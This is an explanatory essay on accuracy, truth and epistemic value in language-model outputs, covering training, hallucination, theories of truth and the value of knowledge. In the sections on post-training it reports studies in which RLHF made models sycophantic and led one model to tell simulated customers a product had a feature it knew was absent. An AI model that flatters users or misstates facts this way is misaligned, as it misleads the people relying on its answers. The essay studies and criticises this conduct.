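# Truth, accuracy and epistemic value in AI-generated information

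## What do accuracy, truth and epistemic value mean?

A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then tune to answer questions and follow instructions. People use these systems to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice on health or law, and the usual test of the output is factual accuracy. AI companies quote accuracy figures when they launch a model, and data-protection authorities ask for accuracy in their guidance. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) cites a review of research on AI in legal work, which found that 80.7% of the studies relied on quantitative metrics, most often measures of whether the system's predictions were correct. Whether factual accuracy is enough is a question for computer science, philosophy and law, which use the word "accuracy" for different things.

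### How a language model produces statements

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which the most probable token might be "be". To write a whole reply, the system picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

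The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a neural network over text, often trillions of words of it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights so that it predicts the next token better. This teaches the network many facts. For example, people who write about Paris mostly put it in France, so a network that has learned this predicts their sentences better. But the training objective doesn't compare a sentence with the thing it describes, so the network is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. This doesn't mean that the finished system can only predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does.

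Cleaner text would not close the gap. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every training text is correct. Their argument turns the model into a judge. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random plausible errors, and let the model count a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement more than a threshold probability. Write err for the share of errors among the statements the model generates, and err_IIV (for "is it valid") for the share of the mixture that it misjudges. Then

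err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that tends to be small after pretraining. So when errors far outnumber valid statements, a model that cannot tell the two apart will also generate errors, at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges them or more. Birthdays are the clearest case. No pattern lets anyone work out a stranger's birthday, and for each right date there are 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it would be a very bad predictor of text.

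The second stage, post-training, makes the network usable as an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations and then on human judgments, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters do catch falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers, but the reward model still learns which answers raters prefer rather than which are true.

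Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how far preference diverges from correctness by testing whether reward models favour sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is correct. They took questions with known answers and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score, and on the rest the correcting replies did. When the researchers then sampled several replies and kept only the top-scoring one, agreement with the mistake became more common on the first group of prompts and rarer on the second.

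Training for satisfaction alone can have worse effects. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop where an assistant told customers whether the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. Before RLHF, a small model (Llama-3-8b) claimed the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases when it knew the feature was absent. After RLHF, it did so in 67.9%. When it had no information either way, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's own probabilities suggested that it still mostly tracked the facts but had stopped reporting them. These are old, small models and the reward was immediate customer satisfaction, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They do show that feedback can make a model's claims less truthful when nobody checks that feedback against the facts.

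Developers now add such checks in some uses. Most recent models can call a search tool, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests. It is less clear how much this helps. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gave web search results to five Qwen3 models and found that their overall performance in detecting, locating and correcting false statements improved. Stronger models gained little, however, and the benefit depended on the quality of the evidence and how well the model filtered it. In the tests for *WildSEEK* (2026), search made no meaningful difference to factuality overall. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.006 and Claude 4.6's fell by 0.026. The two results are compatible if a strong model already has most of the facts a quick search would find.

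Mathematics and programming allow a firmer check. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, and unit tests run a piece of code to check whether it works. Developers can train models directly on the results. If such a reward still favours wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues would attribute the error to how the test was specified. No comparable program can check whether a medicine is safe.

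### Three senses of "accuracy"

Engineers usually use "accuracy" to mean the share of a system's outputs that match a set of reference answers, called the "ground truth". That name can mislead, because the reference answers are sometimes only opinions. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, contrasts two cases. Developers of a tool that detects tumours can test it against what later happened to the patients. Developers of a tool that detects offensive posts have only the opinions of the people who labelled the test posts, so a high score may mean that the tool reproduces the labellers' average view. Even when every label is correct, a system with a high accuracy score can be useless. If 90% of incoming email is spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate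 but blocks every genuine message.

In data protection law, accuracy is a duty about individual records rather than an overall score. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must also take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are wrong for the purpose at hand. A system that is right about 99 people in 100 has an excellent score but still leaves one person with a false record. The ICO does not read the duty as requiring a perfect score, because many outputs are statistically informed guesses about a person. An organisation may hold these if its records mark them as guesses. In *accuracy of training data and model outputs*, a response to a consultation on generative AI, the ICO ties the accuracy a model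 needs to its purpose and accepts that developers can validate ground truth only within limits. The duty covers only personal data, so a false statement about a drug does not breach it.

Philosophers who study degrees of belief apply the term "accuracy" to credences, which are levels of confidence between 0 and 1. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the statement is true, or to 0 if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a common measure of this, the quadratic score. A credence p scores −(1−p)² if the statement is true and −p² if it is false, so the best possible score is 0. Someone who is 90% confident that a drug is safe scores −0.01 if it is safe and −0.81 if it is not. At 60% confidence, the scores are −0.16 and −0.36.

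Under the quadratic score, people do best in the long run by reporting their uncertainty honestly. Suppose two people are each right half the time. One always claims certainty, scores 0 when right and −1 when wrong, and averages −0.5. The other always reports 50% and scores −0.25 every time. In general, someone who thinks a statement has probability p gets the best expected score by reporting p.

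### Truth, justification and epistemic value

In the everyday sense, the statement "this drug is safe in pregnancy" is true if the drug is safe in pregnancy, whether or not the statement matches an answer key. Philosophers disagree about what truth is, for instance whether it is agreement with the facts or fit with a wider body of belief.

Justification is the grounds that make it reasonable to believe a statement, and a belief can be true without it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of Steve, who believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because their pinstriped uniforms look sharp. His belief is true. Yolanda believes the same thing because she knows the team's statistics. Most people would say that Yolanda knows the Yankees are good and Steve doesn't, and would rather be in her position, although both would do equally well betting on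 the team.

Epistemic value is what makes a belief, an answer or a source good from the standpoint of knowing and understanding. Yolanda's belief has some epistemic value that Steve's lacks. In *The Epistemic Point of View*, Carter divides theories of epistemic value into two groups. Veritism is the view that true belief is the only basic epistemic value and that all others serve it. Pluralists deny that truth has this privileged place. The disagreement is easy to exaggerate, since a veritist can also prefer Yolanda's belief to Steve's because people who look at statistics end up with more true beliefs than people who look at uniforms.

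### One question, four answers

Suppose a pregnant woman asks an AI system whether a certain drug, invented for this example, is safe for her. At the usual dose it harms neither mother nor child, but it is dangerous when taken with a common blood-pressure medicine. The system's developers have this question in their test set, with "safe at the usual dose" as the reference answer. A reply gets 1 point if it agrees with the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

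| Reply | What lies behind it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The right answer, warning included, with a citation to a clinical trial | The trial does not exist | 1 |
| (b) The right answer, warning included, stated as certain | A lucky guess | 1 |
| (c) "Trials at the usual dose found no harm to mother or child" | True, but the warning is missing | 1 |
| (d) "I am not sure", with a link to the medicines regulator's page on the drug | The page has the answer and the warning | 0 |

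Three seriously flawed replies pass on this score, while the one that would have led the woman to everything she needed fails. Reply (c) is the most dangerous if she takes the blood-pressure medicine. Liang and colleagues call it "paltering" when someone uses literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its high risks, but an omission can cause harm even when nobody intends to mislead.

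Part of the problem is that the test is crude. Developers could catch the invented trial in (a) by checking citations, and could catch (c) by adding the warning to the reference answer. The lucky guess in (b) is harder to catch, because every word of it is right. The philosophers' measure misses it too, because complete confidence in a true statement earns a perfect score of 0. The overconfidence shows only over many questions, as some guesses turn out to be wrong. The kind of reply in (d) doesn't suit every question. A system that always replied this way would never state a falsehood, but it would be little more useful than a list of links.

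### Three claims that run together

Cases like these lead people to say that accuracy is not enough, which can mean any of three things. The first is that accuracy scores are fallible, since a system can score well and still be wrong when the reference answers are wrong, subjective or out of date. The second is that truth is not the only value, so even perfect reference answers would leave something out, as they do with the lucky guess. The third is that pursuing accuracy does harm. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

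Writers often confuse accuracy, truth and epistemic value. Tshilidzi Marwala's *Never Assume That the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Information Equals the Truth*, a 2024 article for the United Nations University, reports that when Google's Gemini was asked about his grandmother, Tshianeo Marwala, it described him instead. The article presents this as accuracy without truth, but the reply would be wrong under any sensible answer key. Another example, an employee whose productivity figures are correct but don't show approaching burnout, illustrates how a set of true statements can leave something out.

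Li and colleagues argue that stricter accuracy requirements may increase the risk that users trust misinformation, an effect they call the accuracy paradox. Their primary reason is that accuracy is not the same as truth. That reason is not enough by itself, because a gap between the two can be harmless, as when a bathroom scale is slightly off. The argument also depends on their premise that users check a system less as it becomes more accurate, which needs to be tested by experiment. Li and colleagues say they do not regard improving accuracy as undesirable, so the harm they have in mind comes from relying too heavily on accuracy alone.

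## Which theory of truth does a factuality check assume?

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that accuracy is not truth. Whether they are right depends partly on what truth is, and public debate mostly assumes one view of truth. Burghardt (2024) reports in *AI Text Generators and the Truth Paradigm* that German newspaper articles about ChatGPT treat a statement as true if it corresponds to fact. Philosophers have defended several other accounts. Which account is correct makes almost no practical difference when the question is how tall a tower is, but it matters a lot when the question is whether a tax is fair.

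### Five accounts of truth

On the correspondence theory, a belief or statement is true if it matches the way things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that Samuel Ramey, an opera singer, sings. The belief is true because its parts line up with the parts of a fact in the world, which consists of Ramey and the property of singing. If there is no fact of Ramey dancing, the belief that he dances is false. The main argument for the theory is that it seems obvious. Descartes wrote that he had never had any doubts about truth, and dictionaries define it as agreement with reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* reports that 50.8% of philosophers in a 2009 survey of 99 leading departments accepted or leaned towards the theory. The usual objection is that nobody has clearly explained what this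 matching is. For example, it is true that there are no hobbits, but Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, notes that it is unclear what real thing this truth could correspond to.

If the theory is right, a sentence's truth doesn't depend on where it came from. "The tower is 300 metres tall" is true if the tower is 300 metres tall, whether a surveyor or a language model wrote it. An answer key records what its writers believed about the tower, so the key and the model's answer can both be wrong, even in the same way.

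Coherence theorists hold that a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. They usually mean more by this than consistency, because two statements can each be consistent with a system and still contradict each other. The system has to entail the statement, or the two have to help explain each other. Brand Blanshard defended the theory by pointing out that people test beliefs by seeing whether they fit with other beliefs. A perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match an outside reality, so he reasoned that coherence would not be a test of truth if truth were correspondence. Since he held that coherence is a test of truth, he concluded that truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test is infallible. Coherence could be a good but fallible sign that a belief matches the facts.

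Bertrand Russell objected to the coherence theory that there are too many coherent systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* illustrates this with Jane Austen. One coherent set of statements includes her dying in her bed, and another includes her being hanged for murder. Coherence theorists answer that only sets of statements people believe can count, and nobody believes the second set. They have more trouble with the number of sentences Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. Presumably some number is right, but no one's beliefs include it or ever will. Coherence theorists have to deny that there is a truth here, which most people find hard to accept.

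A factuality check doesn't show which theory of truth its users hold. It compares one text with another, as a coherence theorist might, and the people who score a model's answer about a tower don't go out and measure the tower. But Rescher's reply applies here too, because someone who thinks truth is correspondence can still use agreement with trusted documents as a fallible test of it. Even on the coherence theory, a perfectly consistent invented biography is false if it clashes with what people believe about the person.

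The American pragmatists asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) describes three answers. For Charles Sanders Peirce, a true belief is one that investigators would settle on if they could investigate indefinitely. William James connected truth with usefulness "in the long run", without specifying how long. John Dewey preferred the term "warranted assertibility", and held that a claim is neither true nor false until inquiry has tested it. All three complained that the phrase "agreement with reality" is too abstract to help anyone find true beliefs or see why they are worth having. The standard objection to James is that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless. For example, a patient may feel better for believing that a sugar pill is medicine. Peirce's definition has trouble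 with the number of sentences Austen wrote, which no amount of investigation would settle.

For Peirce, an answer key would be provisional, and its writers should expect to revise it. On Dewey's view, if a model writes a sentence about something nobody has investigated, the sentence has no truth value until somebody does. But none of the three pragmatists would call an answer true just because the user liked it.

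The consensus theory comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Li and colleagues summarise it as the view that truth is what a community would agree on under ideal conditions. Roughly, these are conditions in which everyone can speak freely and only the better argument counts. The theory is attractive because someone who claims a statement is true seems to be promising to defend it against anybody's objections. But if the community's members would agree that the tower is 300 metres tall because they have seen good evidence of its height, then the height seems to be what makes the statement true, and their agreement only shows that they have found it out.

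Under the theory, a majority vote among five paid raters doesn't establish truth, because the raters haven't argued the matter out under anything like ideal conditions. A vote among several language models would probably count for even less. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots don't qualify as communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on the norms they follow. Monti is writing about ethics rather than truth, but a system that can't take part in a discussion seems unable to contribute to its conclusion.

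Deflationists think these theories all wrongly assume that truth has a nature to be discovered (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and they think there is nothing deeper to add. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people endorse statements they can't list. Without it, someone who wanted to endorse everything the Pope says would have to repeat every papal statement, including future ones. Correspondence theorists object that the formula about snow covers one sentence and doesn't generalise into an account of truth. *Challenges to deflationary theories of truth* (Armour-Garb, 2012) lists the success argument among the chief challenges to deflationism. People who act on true beliefs tend to get what they want, and if truth helps to explain their success, it looks like a real property.

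Deflationism describes benchmarks rather well. "Ninety per cent of the model's answers are true" is shorthand for a long list of claims about towers, birthdays and capital cities. To mark an answer about a tower's height, a test writer has to find out how tall the tower is, but doesn't need a view about the nature of truth. Supporters of the other theories can agree with this much. The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate theory of truth to imply, for each sentence of a language, the matching statement of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Philosophers can accept that requirement whether or not they think truth is independent of human minds. So a factuality check doesn't have to assume any of the five theories, but it does assume that the question has a right answer and that the people who wrote the answer key were in a good position to find it.

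### A height, a verdict and a tax

Those two assumptions are safer for some questions than for others. Suppose a language model produces the three sentences below.

| Output | Who writes the answer key | What "wrong" means |
|---|---|---|
| "The tower is 300 metres tall" | Surveyors, by measuring | The tower has some other height |
| "Smith is guilty of the burglary" | A court, by its verdict | No court convicted Smith, or Smith didn't do it |
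| "The new sales tax is unfair" | Nobody, or raters who give their opinion | The raters think otherwise |

Even stating a tower's height requires a convention about whether the antenna on the roof counts. Once that is settled, the theories of truth agree in practice, because a careful measurement matches the tower, fits with what else people believe about it and is likely to survive further checks. The answer key can still go out of date. If the owners add a taller mast, a model that gives the new height will be marked wrong until somebody updates the key.

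"Guilty" has two meanings. It can mean that a court convicted Smith. In that case the verdict makes the claim true, and court records are about as good as an answer key can be until an appeal court quashes the conviction. It can also mean that Smith committed the burglary. Then the verdict is only evidence, and if the court convicted an innocent person, a model that repeats the verdict will match the key and say something false. Agreement among jurors doesn't change this even on the consensus theory, because a jury works with limited time and evidence. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by asking whether a court convicted Smith. Some outputs are false in both senses. Li and colleagues cite the case of a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and received an invented story that he had murdered his children.

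The claim "the tax is unfair" is a problem for the correspondence theory, because it isn't clear that there are moral facts for "unfair" to correspond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four responses to this worry, and each would lead to a different answer key. Noncognitivists think moral claims express feelings or commands and are neither true nor false, so they would leave the question out of the test. Error theorists think all moral claims are false, so they would have to mark both "the tax is unfair" and "the tax is fair" wrong. Reductionists, who think moral truths correspond to facts of some other kind, such as facts about social behaviour, could use a survey to find the answer. Philosophers who accept moral facts could write a key, but they would need to say whose judgment of those facts to trust.

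Switching theories doesn't make the question easier. Two taxpayers with opposite politics may each have a coherent set of beliefs, only one of which includes the belief that the tax is unfair. A coherence theorist then seems forced to say that the tax is unfair for one of them and fair for the other. Deflationists can say that "the tax is unfair" is true if and only if the tax is unfair, but that doesn't settle whether it is.

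In practice, developers who want a label for such a sentence ask raters. Munn, Magee and Arora, in *Truth Machines* (2023), looked at how this kind of process produced a working idea of truth for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They argue that the training data, the model's design and the human feedback brought in different and often conflicting ideas of what counts as true, which the system then blended into confident statements. For example, text from the web favours whatever people write most often, even when it is false. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, cites research showing that the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains appears in large collections of text much more often than the correct statement. Raters will counter this bias only if they know the myth is false.

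Some researchers conclude from such cases that truth itself is partly a social product. Jones and Bergen (2024) more carefully write, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, that "our notion of what is true" is always provisional, often socially constructed and likely to carry the biases of the research community. This describes answer keys well, but it concerns what people take to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prominent philosophical position is that we revise our beliefs about what is true, not the truth itself. Suppose an answer key gives a tower's height as 300 metres because a surveyor misread an instrument, and a developer later changes it to 306. A model that had always answered 306 was right even when it lost points, because the tower's height had not changed. If "true" just meant "in agreement with the current key", nobody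 could explain why the change was a correction.

### The argument that accuracy is not truth

Li and colleagues use the variety of theories to argue that accuracy is not truth. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Accuracy is agreement with a "ground truth" dataset that somebody fixed in advance.
2. Philosophers understand truth in many ways. Besides the correspondence, coherence and consensus theories, there is positivism, which grounds truth in empirical verification and logical consistency, and constructivism, on which social, cultural or historical contexts shape it.
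3. Agreement with a dataset may come close to truth in the positivist sense. It is unlikely to pass the tests of the other theories, because they also involve justification, context and interpretive frameworks.
4. So accuracy is not truth.

The third step mistakenly treats the theories as a series of tests that a statement should pass, when they are rival answers to one question. If the correspondence theory is correct, a statement that matches the facts is true whether or not it coheres with anybody's beliefs. If the coherence theory is correct, the correspondence theory is mistaken and nobody needs to apply it. It is also odd to list correspondence among the tests that a verified answer would probably fail, since a measured height is about as clear a case of correspondence as there is.

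Justification and context are not parts of truth either, at least on most views. The philosopher Crispin Wright counts it as a platitude that a statement can be true without being justified, and justified without being true. Steve's belief about the Yankees was true but unjustified. A reply can also be true but lack context. What the reply about the drug trials told the pregnant woman was true, but it was dangerous for her because it left out the warning. Some philosophers do tie truth to justification. Hilary Putnam, for instance, once explained truth as what would be justified under ideal conditions. But that depends on what all the evidence would support in the end, so a bare "300 metres" could pass Putnam's test without any reasons given for it.

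Li and colleagues also argue that accuracy is "statistical, not epistemic", because developers judge it by "token prediction success or benchmark alignment". A model could then improve by getting better at predicting what sounds correct. This worry is fair for token prediction, which rewards a popular myth as readily as a fact, but it is much less convincing for benchmarks. A test with a carefully checked answer key gives no points for answers that only sound correct. If a model's score on new questions about heights rises from 60% to 90% on such a test, the model is producing more true sentences about heights.

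A simpler argument also supports the conclusion that accuracy isn't truth. Answer keys contain mistakes, and a model that repeats one is scored as accurate even though its answer is false. This argument works with any of the five theories, but it supports only the claim that scores are fallible, and the obvious remedy is a better key. Li and colleagues want to show that truth requires something that better matching wouldn't supply, and for that they need a view on which truth is not the same kind of thing everywhere.

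### Truth pluralism

Truth pluralists hold that different properties make statements true in different areas. Cory Wright explains in *On the Functionalization of Pluralist Approaches to Truth* that they are motivated by a problem with the traditional theories, which do well in some areas but run into counterexamples when philosophers extend them to all the others. Correspondence suits claims about physical objects such as towers. For ethics, Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch look to something closer to justification. One candidate is superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if there is a good case for it that would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. Lynch adds that the beliefs supporting a moral claim must also keep fitting the facts outside morality, so a coherent moral outlook built on false economics would not qualify.

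This needn't make the word "true" ambiguous. Lynch treats truth as a role that several properties can fill, much as a spring trap and a sheet of glue can both be mousetraps.

Pluralism allows a much better version of the argument. A surveyor's measurement is good evidence of what makes a sentence about a tower true. But "the tax is unfair" would be true because the case for it would stand up to every further objection. An answer key compiled from raters' opinions records what some people thought on a particular day, mostly before they had heard the objections. Matching it perfectly would show little about whether the claim is true, and hiring more raters would add opinions without testing the claim any further.

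The better version is also narrower. Birthdays, doses and capital cities remain matters of correspondence, so most factuality benchmarks are unaffected. It also allows some moral claims in answer keys. The claim that slavery was unjust has survived so much argument that a developer could reasonably include it. Accuracy and truth diverge where people are still arguing, as they are about most taxes.

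The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* lists mixed compounds and mixed inferences among pluralism's own difficulties. An example of a mixed compound is "The tax takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, and it is unfair." The first half is about money and the second about ethics, so it isn't obvious which property would make the whole sentence true. An example of a mixed inference starts from the premises that this tax falls hardest on the poor and that any such tax is unfair, and concludes that this tax is unfair. A valid argument is supposed to carry truth from premises to conclusion, but these premises would be true in different ways. Lynch can answer that the argument preserves the general property of being true, whichever property fills that role in each sentence. Philosophers still dispute whether correspondence and superassertibility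 are similar enough to fill one role.

Answers to policy questions are full of such mixtures. Mácha describes a way of checking them that splits an output into its smallest claims, verifies each one separately and keeps only those with support. For the sentence about the tax, this method would test the claim about household incomes but would have nothing to test the claim about fairness against. Readers should know that the resulting score covers only the claim about incomes.

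### Do language models work on a coherence theory?

Mácha thinks that the design of language models favours coherence, but that they fall short even of a coherence theory of truth. Such theories concern relations between propositions, the claims that sentences express and that can be true or false. A language model learns from relations between words, without observing what the words describe. According to Mácha, its coherence holds between tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model has learned which words go with which, and has no separate grasp of the claim they add up to. If Mácha is right, the argument that language models embody a coherence theory, and so can't aim at correspondence, starts from a false premise.

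Mácha argues that to produce only true claims, a system must be able to represent truth, and so must represent propositions, the things that are true or false. On this view, current models have no structure that stores a proposition together with its truth value, so truth can't constrain what they generate. Mácha distinguishes this truth representation problem from the truth source problem, which is that training texts, users' prompts and search results don't reliably mark which statements are true. Developers could solve either problem without solving the other.

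Part of the evidence comes from attempts to correct individual facts inside a model. In one experiment that Mácha cites, researchers edited a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it would answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes from this that the network has no dedicated place for a fact. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that the model represents no propositions, because a model can store facts in overlapping places that make them hard to edit one at a time.

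Other philosophers are more optimistic. David Chalmers cites research suggesting that a network's middle layers store factual associations, and thinks that propositions could be built from the concepts the network already represents. He also suggests that the best possible next-word prediction may require generally true beliefs about the world. Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states content about the world beyond language, because it selects those states for leading to outputs that meet norms such as factual accuracy.

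Mácha replies that fine-tuning has side effects like the one with Moscow, and that the most probable sentence is often not the true one. The reply to Chalmers also relies on Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which requires anyone interpreting a speaker to assume that most of what the speaker says is true. Mácha argues that language models produce so many falsehoods that nobody can assume this about them. This is the weakest part of the case, because the principle allows for many errors as long as most of what the speaker says is true. Chalmers also notes that current systems give consistently correct answers on many subjects.

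Even if Mácha is right about how the models work, their sentences can still correspond to the facts, just as a mechanical clock can show the right time without representing any propositions. Mácha accepts that a model is accurate when it states that Paris is the capital of France. The thesis is about why models go wrong, and if it is correct, people have more reason to check their output. As a remedy, Mácha proposes representing simple propositions directly in the network's basic layer of vectors. That would address the representation problem but not the source problem, since developers would still have to decide which propositions to enter as true.

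## What can be missing from an answer that is true?

Steve and Yolanda both had a true belief about the Yankees, but only Yolanda had good reasons for it. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether this difference matters and why. Their answers are also relevant to what, if anything, is wrong with a chatbot's lucky guess.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares two guides to the city of Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Either guide will get travellers there, so Socrates concludes that correct opinion is just as useful as knowledge. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more, a question philosophers call the Meno problem.

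In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless their owners tied them down. A person ties down a true opinion by working out the reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road to Larissa that seems at first to lead the wrong way. A traveller who only has a true opinion about the road may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the road is less likely to. Similarly, a woman who has read in a chatbot's reply that a drug is safe in pregnancy may give up that true belief as soon as a relative disagrees, because she doesn't know the reasons for it.

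Stability can't be the whole answer, because a stubborn person's lucky guess can be very stable. Socrates wanted beliefs that stay in place because of the reasons for them. It is still unclear what the reasons add if the belief is true anyway.

### Why a reliable source seems to add nothing

Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, put veritism in one line: "All that matters in inquiry is the acquisition of true belief." Alvin Goldman defends veritism and is also a reliabilist, someone who thinks that knowledge is true belief from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. The two views together lead to the swamping problem:

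1. Knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process.
2. If a belief is true, coming from a reliable process doesn't make it any more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief that comes from an unreliable process.

Linda Zagzebski supports the second step by comparing beliefs to espresso. A good cup tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. People want reliable machines because they want good coffee, so reliability adds nothing to a cup that is already good. In the same way, the value of truth "swamps" the value of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this problem affects any view on which justification is valuable only as a means to truth. On such a view, the evidence behind a true answer would add nothing to the answer's value.

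Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis think this proves too much. They argue that if a means adds no value once its end has been achieved, it should also add none once the end has not been achieved. Justification would then add no value to any belief, true or false. Dutant (*In Defence of Swamping*, 2013) thinks the problem survives this objection, and proposes giving up the idea that knowledge is better than true belief. In Dutant's view, knowledge only seems better because people confuse value with expected value. An answer from a reliable source is a better bet than a guess before anyone checks, but it is no better if both turn out to be true. Even if Dutant is right, reliability matters a great deal to people who use AI systems, since they usually have to decide whether to believe a reply before they know if it is true.

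Goldman and Olsson try to show that knowledge really is better. Olsson prefers an argument from conditional probability. A driver on the way to Larissa reaches two forks and relies on a navigation system at both. Suppose, to put invented numbers on their example, that a good system is right at 95% of forks and a bad one, which guesses, at 50%. Both happen to be right at the first fork, so the driver would have the same true belief with either. The prospects at the second fork are different:

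P(right at fork 2 | right at fork 1, good system) = 0.95

P(right at fork 2 | right at fork 1, bad system) = 0.50

If ten more forks followed, the good system would have about a 60% chance of being right at all of them (0.95¹⁰) and the bad one about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰). So someone who gets a true belief from a reliable source is normally more likely to get further true beliefs, which a veritist can count as a benefit.

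Goldman and Olsson admit that this depends on four empirical conditions: similar problems must come up again, the method must remain available, the person must use it again, and a method that is reliable for one problem must be reliable for similar ones. Chatbot users do ask more questions, and they tend to return to a system that has worked well for them. The last condition is less secure, because users can't easily tell which questions are similar. A model that reliably gives the birthdays of presidents may be unreliable on questions about a minor poet.

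Critics object that the first right answer doesn't cause the later ones. A driver whose good system made a rare mistake at the first fork would still have a 95% chance of getting the right answer at the second. The extra value therefore seems to belong to the navigation system rather than to the true belief. This is a serious problem for an account of why knowledge is valuable, but it matters much less to someone choosing an AI system, who wants to know how good the system is as a source of many answers.

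Goldman prefers a psychological explanation of why people rate knowledge above true belief. On his account, people first value good motives because they tend to lead to good actions, and then come to value them for their own sake. That is why a kind act from a good motive seems better than the same act from a selfish one. People may have come to value reliable ways of forming beliefs for their own sake in the same way. Goldman and Olsson concede that this doesn't happen with every useful thing, since relief from a headache is no better for having come from an aspirin. Their explanation also doesn't show that people are right to rate knowledge above true belief. They reply that philosophers have little evidence about epistemic value apart from such judgments.

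### Right by luck

On the traditional account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases that meet all three conditions but don't seem to be knowledge. A chatbot can easily produce such a case. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot when the last ferry leaves for a small island. She has checked its timetable answers many times and found them correct. This time it confuses the island with another of the same name and gives that island's time, 18:40. By coincidence, the last ferry to Ana's island also leaves at 18:40.

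Ana has a true belief and a good reason for it, and she will catch her ferry. But her reason depends on the false assumption that the reply was about her island. If she asks about the fare or the Sunday service, she will probably get the other island's details. If a friend doubts the time and asks for the source, she will send a link to the wrong ferry company. The answer has no connection with the fact that makes it true, and she could not discover this from its wording.

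Some philosophers doubt that this lack matters. Olsson (2011), in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Mark Kaplan thought inquiry gained nothing from ruling out Gettier's kind of luck. Olsson thinks it does gain something, because someone who learned about the mix-up could fairly criticise Ana's reasons while agreeing with her conclusion. A belief that doesn't depend on a false assumption is safe from that criticism.

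Ernest Sosa's account explains what went wrong more directly. He assesses an attempt by whether it succeeds, whether it shows skill, and whether it succeeds because of that skill. For example, an archer may shoot well, but one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, so it hits the target. The shot was skilful and successful, but it didn't succeed because it was skilful. The chatbot's reply about the ferry was like that shot. Sosa, John Greco and others hold that knowledge is a success that comes from ability, and that people value such successes for their own sake but don't value lucky ones in that way.

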